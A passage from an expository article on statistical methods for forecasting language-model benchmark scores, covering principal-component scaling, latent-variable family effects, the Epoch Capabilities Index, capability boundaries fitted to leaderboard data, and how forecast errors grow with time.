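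Principal components are uncorrelated in the sample used to calculate them, so a regression on them has variance inflation factors of 1. Some of the coefficients can still be imprecise, because the standard error is σ/(d√n) for a component with standard deviation d across n models. Dropping the components that vary least removes the coefficients with the largest standard errors.

The scores of four Llama models from Meta on two benchmarks illustrate how this works. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval is the programming test described earlier. Ruan and colleagues published the scores, but the components here are calculated from these four models alone.

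| Model | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 35.7 | 12.8 | −16.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 13B | 47.6 | 15.9 | −4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama 30B | 58.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 65B | 63.9 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Code Llama 34B (not in the fit) | 55.0 | 47.6 | 13.6 | 26.3 |

MMLU and HumanEval scores correlate at 0.99 across the four Llama models. Component 1, which is 0.94 times the centred MMLU score plus 0.35 times the centred HumanEval score, captures 99.8% of the variance. Component 2 is −0.35 times the centred MMLU score plus 0.94 times the centred HumanEval score, and its standard deviation is only 0.58 points. In a regression on both components, the coefficient on component 2 would have a standard error 23 times as large as the coefficient on component 1.

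If w is the true coefficient of component 2 and t is a model's score on that component, keeping the component adds t² times the squared standard error of the estimated coefficient to the expected squared error of that model's prediction, before the sigmoid is applied. Dropping it adds t²w² instead, so dropping is better whenever w is smaller in magnitude than the standard error, as it probably is here. But both errors grow with t², and t is 45 standard deviations from the mean for Code Llama 34B, which Meta trained on additional program code.

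Without component 2, Code Llama 34B looks almost identical to Llama 65B and gets the same forecast on every task, although it solves twice as many HumanEval problems. If a new programming task had a w of 0.1, component 2 would change the Llama models' scores by about 2 points or less, but it would raise Code Llama's expected score from 50% to 93%.

Ruan and colleagues' sample includes several families trained on code, so their three components capture how these families differ from the others. If all 77 models were about equally good or bad at a skill, no component would represent it, even if later models differed greatly in that skill.

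Keeping a component with little variance has the opposite risk. For three-digit subtraction, the fitted weights on the three components were 6.0, 8.7 and 39.6. Converted into weights on individual benchmarks, they imply that a model would improve from 50% to 97% at subtraction if it scored 10 points higher on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, and the same on every other benchmark. For two-digit multiplication, the same change implies an improvement from 50% to only 66%. Pronouns have little to do with either task, so the large weight on XWinograd is more plausibly a product of correlated benchmarks than a real effect. It causes little prediction error as long as the benchmark scores keep rising together.

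### Tests on stronger and later models

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicting the performance of the other 30. They focused mainly on four tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Earlier researchers had reported "emergent" abilities on these tasks, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. On the arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models were already close to perfect, so the team cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed a mathematics benchmark from the inputs.

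The scores followed smooth S-curves, and the components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute or model size did. The team also repeated the comparison with test sets ranging from 60% to 5% of the models. Three components had a much lower overall error than compute in seven of eight set-ups for these tasks. The advantage was smaller for the average score across many reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where compute alone gave reasonable forecasts. For phonetic transcription, the predicted curve did not match the real one exactly.

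The agent tests used a separate sample of models trained to follow instructions. The team held out the top 10% of models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and predicted their performance from the weaker models. The predictions were accurate for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. This is modest evidence because the test included so few systems. When the team held out the top 20% on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

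The team ran a stronger test by registering its forecasts in advance. It published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and by September had tested them on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any Llama model in the original sample. The formulas accurately predicted performance on the emergent tasks. They were less accurate for a set of school mathematics problems when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, but still more accurate than forecasts from compute.

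The team fixed the formulas first, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the new models. The test does not show that anyone could have forecast Llama 3.1's abilities before Meta trained it, because the formulas needed its benchmark scores. They also rely on those scores to measure skill accurately. If a developer's training data contains benchmark questions, the components and the forecast will both be too high. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not model it.

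### Is the first component just model size?

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a component that captures 80% of the variance largely reflects model size rather than capability. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. He first applied factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but gives each subtask its own error term. One latent factor accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance, and a curve in log model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

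More than half of the variation therefore has other sources, and Kearns's other results also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. After he removed the effect of size from every subtask, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The dominant factor disappeared when he put the scores on a logistic scale, both in his preferred model, which includes size, and in a model without it. In both cases the three largest factors accounted for about 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The single dominant factor was thus partly a result of fitting straight lines to S-shaped relationships.

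A component that closely tracked model size could still predict well because it is calculated from scores, so a small but unusually capable model would get a high value. The correlation with size matters more when someone interprets the component as a skill such as reasoning.

Kearns also argues that principal components overfit the observed benchmarks. They count all variation as capability, including quirks of one test such as its answer format, and carry those quirks into forecasts for other tests. His own model gives each benchmark a separate error term, as in factor analysis, and includes an effect of model size on each capability.

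To compare the methods, he hid one subtask at a time and estimated five capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the hidden subtask's scores for the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted them for the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared errors over all 19 subtasks, on a logistic scale where an increase of 1 raises a score from 50% to 73% if random guessing would score zero.

| Predictors | Lowest 80% (fitted) | Top 20% (held out) |
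|---|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Kearns's model had lower held-out error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). His test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predict the same subtasks, and on his published errors it gives a p-value of about 0.18. One subtask, on sequences of events, accounts for 70% of the gap between the two methods. The evidence that principal components overfit is therefore weak, but both methods clearly improve on size alone.

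### Family effects and prediction intervals

In step 3 of Ruan and colleagues' method, every family has its own slope and intercept for each component. With 21 families and three components, that makes 126 coefficients to estimate from at most 231 component scores. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, reduce this number by giving all families the same slopes. In their framework, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has several latent skills, each with the form

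skill = a_f + b₁·log N + b₂·log D + b₃·log N·log D.

The family effect a_f covers everything that makes family f better or worse than expected from its size and data. It is normally distributed across families with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score on each benchmark is a weighted sum of the skills, passed through a sigmoid that allows for guessing. Individual scores scatter around that value.

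Cai and colleagues fitted four skills (mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning) to results from 285 models on 12 benchmarks. They let the family effects on different skills correlate, whereas principal components are uncorrelated by construction. The estimated correlations of logical reasoning with mathematics and with common sense were both above 0.5. A family that does unexpectedly well on one benchmark should therefore do better than expected on related ones.

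The family effects are large. For models trained on a trillion tokens, the estimated slope for mathematics is 0.432 per unit of the natural logarithm of model size, so one standard deviation of the family effect has the same effect as a change in size of about tenfold (e^(1/0.432) ≈ 10). For common sense, the slope is 0.840 and the equivalent change in size is a factor of 3.3.

This changes which sources of uncertainty an interval has to include. Ruan and colleagues calculated 95% intervals around their forecasts, which were wider on tasks where few of the fitted models scored above chance. Cai and colleagues simulate a new model's score by drawing the shared coefficients from their estimated distribution, then a family effect consistent with the scores of other models in the same family, and finally the scatter of an individual score. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of many simulated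 scores.

They tested the intervals on models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, leaving each model out of the fit but keeping smaller models from the same family. Nearly all the intervals contained the real score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, were wide. Most of the width came from the scatter of individual scores rather than uncertainty about the coefficients.

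This result depends on the siblings' scores. A new family has no scores from which to estimate a_f, so its 95% range extends almost two standard deviations in each direction. For mathematics at a trillion tokens, a shift that large is equivalent to making the model about 90 times larger or smaller.

The shared slopes also depend on the assumption that family effects are unrelated to size and data. If newer families have better training methods and also use more text, b₂ will include some of the benefit of those methods. Comparisons within a family would avoid this error, but they provide little information about the effect of data. For example, all Llama 2 models in Ruan and colleagues' table used 2 trillion tokens, and all Pythia models used 0.3 trillion. The slope for data therefore comes mostly from comparisons between families.

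Cai and colleagues also used the slopes to calculate the best model size for a given compute budget. At about 4 × 10²¹ operations, the calculated optimum is 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens for mathematics, and 4.45 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense.

The formula produces these extremes when b₃ is close to zero. Skill is then nearly linear in the logarithms of size and data, so the best choice at a fixed budget is to increase the input with the larger slope until one of the two reaches its limit. Cai and colleagues kept size and data each within the range of existing models, but they did not restrict the combination. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters, for example, used less than a thirtieth of the recommended data.

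### How many independent families support the law

Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the true values as the number of model families grows, and their standard errors shrink with the square root of that number. The proof assumes that the families are independent. They count 170 families among the 285 models, but they treat a fine-tuned version, such as Llama 3 Instruct, as a separate family from its base model. When they compared Yi-1.5 with its chat version, they found a clear difference in instruction following and minimal differences in the other skills. If the 170 families were 85 such pairs, with effects correlated at 0.8 within each pair, an average over them would be only as precise as one over 94 independent families.

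Kearns's sample is much larger, but its models come from only 64 architectures, and many are probably slight variations of the same base model. Kearns describes an earlier analysis of the same leaderboard by Ilić and Gignac, which began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Because Kearns splits the models by score, near-copies of one model can fall on both sides of the split.

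In Ruan and colleagues' test by scale, the published table lists 47 fitted models from 15 families, and two of these families, Pythia and OPT, supply 16 of the models. With the within-family correlation of 0.6 assumed earlier, an average over the 47 models is about as precise as an average over 14 independent ones. Ruan and colleagues' attempt to reduce testing also shows how much the models overlap. They used a formula to pick the families whose component scores best cover the range of the full set. The 12 models it selected predicted the stronger models' performance about as well as all 47 did, while randomly chosen subsets did much worse.

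Most of the test models are also related to the fitted ones. Of the 30 stronger models, 17 belong to families with smaller models in the fit. Another nine belong to new families from developers already in the fit, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Code Llama. Only four, from Mistral AI and 01.AI, come from developers with no model in the fit. Of the six families that Ruan and colleagues name from their registered test, only Jamba, from AI21 Labs, comes from a developer absent from the original sample of base models. The tests therefore support forecasts for larger or newer models from known developers much better than forecasts for a new developer's models.

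## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues' method starts from every model's scores on the same eight benchmarks. No single set of benchmarks covers a long period, because most stop separating the best models within a few years, sometimes within months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead joins overlapping sets of results into one scale. Epoch AI applies this method to continuously updated data and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says combines 41 benchmarks.

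### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method rests on one equation:

score = sigmoid(α·(C − D)).

C is a model's capability, and D is a benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

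On the paper's scale, OpenAI's o3 has a capability of 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65, both at high reasoning effort. WinoGrande, an older test of what pronouns refer to, has D = 0 and α = 1. The equation predicts that o3 will score 92.5% on it and GPT-5 93.4%, a gap that noise would easily hide. A benchmark with D = 2.5 and α = 4 would separate the two models clearly, with predicted scores of 51% and 65%.

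Ho and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares, with a small penalty on large parameter values, to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Even after they left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, about four fifths of the cells in the table of models and benchmarks were empty. The fit has 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores. It shows capability rising over time without assuming it, because it uses neither release dates nor training compute.

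### Anchor points and links between eras

Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any difference C − D, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. No additional scores can therefore determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. According to Epoch AI, the published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

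Even with fixed points, linking old results to new ones requires models tested on both old and new benchmarks. Without such models, an analyst could shift or stretch the older half of the scale separately and get an equally good fit. With a few, the data determine that shift and stretch only weakly.

Suppose five models took both an old and a new benchmark, each with a known slope of 2. The log odds of their scores, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.45. Each model then gives an estimate of the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks with an error of 0.45 × √2/2 = 0.32 units, and averaging over five models reduces the error to 0.14. If a chain of five such links connects the earliest benchmark to the latest, the error grows to 0.32 units, which is about seven months of progress at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. All models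 at the far end share this error, so adding more new models does not reduce it. Uncertainty about the slopes would make it larger.

The real data are thinnest before 2023, with only about 100 scores, and the main analysis excludes them. Including them lowers the estimated rate of frontier progress from 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46), and the intervals barely overlap. Progress may have been slower in those years, but the early scores are too weakly linked to the later ones to tell how much of the difference is real. Epoch AI also advises caution with index values from before 2023.

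The choice of benchmarks matters less. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with random benchmarks left out and got a median rate of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the estimates between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't come from a small group of benchmarks, but this check cannot rule out a break that all the benchmarks share.

### A fit with no best solution

Least squares treats every score as equally noisy, although a test with 30 tasks is noisier than one with 3,000. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to correct for this by estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark, but found that no best fit exists. The study used a similar statistical model and 4,605 scores from 782 AI models on 64 benchmarks.

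A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the parameters under which the observed scores are most probable. If a benchmark's curve passes exactly through all its scores, halving the estimated noise doubles the probability density of each one. The benchmark with the fewest scores in Zhu's table has five, so each halving multiplies their joint density by 32, and the density can grow without limit. Fitting all five scores exactly may require changing the five models' estimated positions, which makes their other scores less probable, but only by a limited amount. The estimated noise therefore shrinks towards zero, and the five scores on this benchmark determine the positions of the five models.

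Zhu also tried a beta distribution, which suits percentages because it covers only the range from 0 to 1, but its likelihood has no maximum either. Scores on most of the benchmarks can take only a limited set of values, so several models tie, which lets the estimated precision grow without bound.

Giving all benchmarks the same noise level, 0.449 on the log-odds scale, made the fit stable. Zhu also fitted ten well-connected benchmarks first and kept their parameters fixed while fitting the rest, so that new benchmarks with few scores could not distort the scale. However, any defect in these ten benchmarks affects all the other estimates.

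On six of the anchors, models with the same estimated capability but different release years had systematically different scores, possibly because some models had trained on the test questions. Refitting without the six barely changed the ranking of 496 models (a rank correlation of 0.998). Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.55 standard deviations in the refit, compared with 1.48 in the original fit.

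The spacing between individual models changed more. Zhu uses capability to estimate how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. This estimate dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 log units a year when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. The drop was smaller, and compatible with zero, under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance. Two scales can therefore give the same ranking and average rate of progress but different distances between particular models.

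### The forecast and later results

Ho and colleagues define the frontier as the models that set a new capability record when they were released. Their rate of 0.55 units a year implies a gain of 1.65 units over three years, although the paper's forecast chart gives 1.8. Either gain would put the frontier at about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. This difference between the two gains is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate, which allows for a gain of 1.35 to 2.01 units.

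To test the method, the team extrapolated the trend as it stood in September 2024. Progress over the following year was slightly greater than the extrapolation predicted. Every model that set a record after the October 2024 cutoff, including o1, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The team deliberately made the test hard by choosing a cutoff when these models were about to appear. A stricter test would also re-estimate the scale using only scores from before the cutoff, but the paper does not describe doing this.

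The team also fitted two straight lines with a free break point. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 that the team required for a detection. Both slopes lie outside the 95% interval for the single line's slope, which covers uncertainty in the average rate but not a change in the rate. Over three years, the two slopes would give gains of 1.06 and 2.07 units.

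The break is uncertain. On simulated data with no acceleration, the detection method falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. The estimated date of the break is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning models contributed to the acceleration.

The published index uses different units from the paper's, but ratios of slopes can be compared. Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress was about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. This is close to the paper's 1.95, as expected, because the underlying data overlap heavily. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from September 2026, is a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year over the same period.

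The paper's scale can be converted to the index only roughly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 or 0.68 units apart in the paper, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecast of 0.55 units a year therefore corresponds to about 13 to 16 index points a year, and it has held for its first eleven months. By contrast, extending the earlier rate of 8 points a year from September 2024 would have given a forecast about 12 points too low two years later.

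### Do the benchmarks measure one capability?

The index assumes that one number describes each model. The main evidence for this is that benchmarks tend to agree with each other, as described earlier, with median rank correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. Individual benchmarks also correlate with the index, with a median of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI points out that some of this agreement is built in, because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

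Some of these correlations rest on as few as five shared models. Two unrelated benchmarks would rank five models identically, or with one neighbouring pair swapped, about 4% of the time, and either result gives a correlation of at least 0.9. Epoch AI warns that the wide span of release dates also inflates the correlations. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with release date, the shared trend alone would give them a correlation of 0.49. A measured correlation of 0.73 would then fall to 0.47 among models released at the same time.

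Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after the main dimension is accounted for. The first principal component captures about half the variance in the scores, and its largest weights, which make up 80% of the total, are all positive and similar in size. The second component has positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on visual tests and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all from Anthropic's Claude family, while the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

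This component is only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It also depends partly on missing scores that the analysis estimated from the five most similar models. And five Claude models are closer to one observation of Anthropic's methods than to five independent ones. But the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, and Ho and colleagues found similar deviations on individual benchmarks. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

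The Epoch AI essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and benchmarks rise together because developers work on all of them. Today's scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. But in the contingent world, the correlation would break if developers stopped investing in some skills, and strong results on existing tests would give little reason to expect success on a skill nobody had trained for. The essay treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

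Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) shows that two reasonable tests can disagree about the number of dimensions. The main data are the scores of 96 model configurations from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of these are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tool use.

The structural test keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it captures, exceeds the 95th percentile for random data. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

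For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

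A secondary skill can slightly improve predictions even if it is too weak to pass the structural threshold in a sample of 96. But the predictive test did not separate older models from newer ones, so it does not show whether three factors would also forecast later models better. Release date accounts for half the variation in Zhu's first factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6% in a three-factor fit, although the interval for the drop includes zero.

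Adding dimensions also makes the fit harder to determine. A Bayesian version of the index, which estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter, rates every model on four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale. But only 6% of the cells in its table have a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs converged to two different sets of skills.

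The analysts had included human results in the data, and their runs agreed on one set only after they assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on agent tasks. A rising trend in a skill with little test data may also come partly from the assumption that newer models improve.

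### From the index to a single score

The average rate of frontier progress is the best-supported result, since it changes little when analysts drop benchmarks at random. The index can also rank models whose scores are far apart. Epoch AI gives o1-mini (September 2024) a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, and o3 (April 2025) a score of 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about two weeks before o3, scores 144.6, but its interval extends to 147.3 and overlaps o3's, so the order of those two is less certain.

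Predictions for a single benchmark are much less precise. Ho and colleagues' statistical model has a mean squared error of 0.0098, so its predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points on benchmarks used to fit it. The error can be larger for a specialised AI model, which Epoch AI notes may have a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

Even a correct forecast of the index can leave the score on a new benchmark almost unknown, because the score also depends on the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which early results often cannot determine. Suppose the best current model scores 2%. Then α·(C − D) = −3.9, which fits a slope of 2 and a difficulty 1.95 units above the model's capability as well as a slope of 4 and a difficulty 0.97 units above it. If the frontier then rises by one unit, which takes a little under two years at the forecast rate, the expected score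 is 13% in the first case and 53% in the second. Scores from several models of different capability would help to separate the two cases, but on a hard new benchmark they may all be close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

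## Predicting benchmark scores of later models

To predict scores on a single benchmark, forecasters often fit that benchmark's own results instead of using the general index. A common method uses a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss, then a second curve to convert that loss into a score. Loss can follow a smooth law over a long range, as Delphi's did, but scores on individual tasks are much less regular.

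### Single tasks and averages

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. In the simplest case, a task's score y is a linear function of a transformed version of the loss x, the model's error on held-out text, for example y = a·e^(cx) + b. The scores lay close to such a line on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%).

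The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so the percentage depends partly on how the team judged the plots. The team sorted the other 28 tasks into five types: those where scores got worse as the loss improved (inverse scaling), changed direction, scattered widely around a trend, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply along an S-curve.

The 39% is the share of tasks that one kind of formula fits closely, and does not measure forecasting accuracy. Tasks whose scores follow an S-curve count as irregular here, yet Ruan and colleagues predicted several such tasks well from principal components. A formula that closely fits the scores of small models can also fail for larger ones.

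Small changes in setup altered the trends. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. When they measured loss on code instead, training on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the loss measurement from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

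They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's results but fit a scaling law well in the other's. The groups had used different architectures, prompts, and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a trend in only one group's results, because the other group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

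Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures that are now several generations old. Its forecasts of average scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. Errors were below 10% for more than half of the individual tasks, but far larger for some. Forecasts were also poor when all the fitted models scored low, because low scores reveal little about where a steep rise will begin.

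Averaging forecasts across tasks reduces only the errors that differ between tasks. Suppose the forecasts for 20 tasks each have a typical error of 12 points, and the errors correlate at 0.2. The formula for the effective number of models also applies to tasks, and it gives an error of 12 × √(4.8/20) = 5.9 points for the average. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not reduce the error below 5.4 points, because all the tasks share that part of it.

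### Fitting one period and predicting the next

Those studies compared small models with large ones, but a forecast for next year's models must also account for new training methods. In the main hold-out test by release date, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to models from one period and checked them on models from the next.

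The data come from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where anyone could submit a model. Most entries are post-trained models, meaning that someone took a base model and trained it further, for example to follow instructions. All versions of one base model count as having the same compute, although their scores differ widely. The team therefore estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed:

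q(z) = y₀ + L·sigmoid(a + βz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The curve starts at y₀, never falls, and levels off at y₀ + L.

The team fitted the curve by minimizing a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which is 0.98 times the distance for a score above the curve and 0.02 times the distance for a score below it. Raising the curve slightly reduces the loss by 0.98 times the increase in height for each score above it, and adds 0.02 times that increase for each score below. These changes balance when 2% of the scores lie above the curve, whereas least squares would put the curve through the middle of the data.

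The highest score at each level of compute would be simpler to use, but it rises merely because more people submit models, and it depends on outliers. One post-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this case, but they note that leaked test questions can cause such jumps.

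Coverage error measures how well an old boundary describes new models. It is the share of new models at or below the boundary, minus the intended 98%. If 12 of 200 new models exceed the boundary, coverage is 94% and the error is −4 percentage points. A negative error means more than the intended 2% of new models exceed the boundary.

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the error on this measure can never be larger than +2 points, even if the boundary is far too high. An error "within 2%" therefore guarantees only that at most 4% of the new models beat the boundary, which is twice the intended share. The measure also counts a model that beats the boundary by one point the same as one that beats it by thirty. The pinball loss does take distance into account, but it penalizes a boundary that is too high only lightly.

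Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each through March 2025. They fitted each of the first three periods and tested each fit on the next period. The table shows the absolute errors averaged over the three tests and six benchmarks.

| Form of the boundary | Coverage error, same period (points) | Coverage error, next period (points) | Pinball loss, next period (× 1,000) |
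|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.23 |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.92 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.93 |

The sigmoid transferred to the next period about as well as the more flexible curve. Separate constants fit their own period best but lost more accuracy in the next one. Ignoring compute raised the coverage error by only 1.4 points but raised the pinball loss by 26%.

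The coverage error stayed within 2 points on four of the six benchmarks: BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The error was largest on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, where too many newer models beat the old boundary, especially in the earliest test. The same happened, to a lesser degree, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

The mathematics boundary kept rising when later models were included. In a separate fit that included these models and release date, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the earliest date to 94% at the latest on mathematics, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold model size fixed but let compute vary. If newer models of a given size were trained on more text, the date effect includes the benefit of that text, so the rise on MMLU-Pro is compatible with no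 change in the boundary at a given amount of compute.

The rolling tests measure whether a boundary transfers over time. They use only the range of compute that both periods cover, so they provide no evidence about extrapolating to more compute than the fitted models used.

The periods also share many base models. Zhang and colleagues list the base models with at least ten entries in a period, and these account for about 1,100 entries in the first quarter of 2025. Nearly 90% of these entries use a base model that was also listed for the previous quarter. Llama 3 8B supplied 197 of them, so its top 2% is about four models. The tests are therefore strongest as evidence that three more months of post-training seldom pushed the same base models past the old boundary.

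### Models released after the leaderboard closed

Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues then ran the same benchmarks on models released from April 2024 to March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard, and published the results as Proteus-2k. The paper gives the number of these models as 2,000 in some places and 2,400 in others, but its breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346.

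The team divided models released after the leaderboard closed into those built on base models already listed there and those built on new families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On five benchmarks, nearly all the scores stayed below the old boundaries. On MATH Lvl 5, several models clearly exceeded the old boundary, and the boundary rose mainly at high compute.

This check covers a longer gap than the rolling tests and includes families that had no influence on the fit, but it is weaker than it looks. The three clearly new families in the breakdown account for only 171 models, and at most 124 more could belong to other new families. The team also selected models partly by their popularity on Hugging Face, so the sample may not resemble the leaderboard's entries. About 27 of the 1,346 models should score above a well-calibrated 98% boundary. If almost none do, the boundary is a safe ceiling but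 probably too high an estimate of the 98th percentile for this group.

The stability does not hold for every set of benchmarks. On the leaderboard's first version, the boundaries for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third, all six benchmarks had saturated, and extra compute brought little or no gain on any except MMLU. Among leading commercial models, scores rose with compute on GPQA's hardest subset but not on two mathematics tests.

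### How errors grow with the gap in time

The rolling tests predict only one period ahead. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted the science ability of models from early 2026 by having AI judges compare them with reference models from an earlier period, and varied how much earlier that period was. On the paper's scale, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023.

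Progress only partly explains why errors grew. They also grew when the predicted models were older than the reference models. The errors depended on the distance between the two groups, in either direction.

New test questions cause a similar loss of predictive accuracy even when the models stay the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, to predict models' success rates on a later month's problems from an earlier month's results. With 28 models merged into 20 base families, the average error rose from 0.082 for predictions one month ahead to 0.187 for predictions twelve months ahead.

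Predicting a later model's scores is considerably easier when a few of its scores are already known. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method estimates two numbers for each model from its available scores and uses them to predict the missing ones. For each of 27 newer models, they fitted the method only to data from before the model's release, then gave it five of that model's scores. The median error in predicting the remaining scores was 4.83 points.

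That is close to the 4.6 points they found when they hid scores at random, regardless of date. The five scores place the new model among the older ones, so the method needs no assumption about how fast AI is improving. Like Ruan and colleagues' method, it cannot predict the scores of a model that does not exist yet. Half of the errors are larger than the median, which does not show how large the worst ones are.

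### Stable coefficients and accurate predictions

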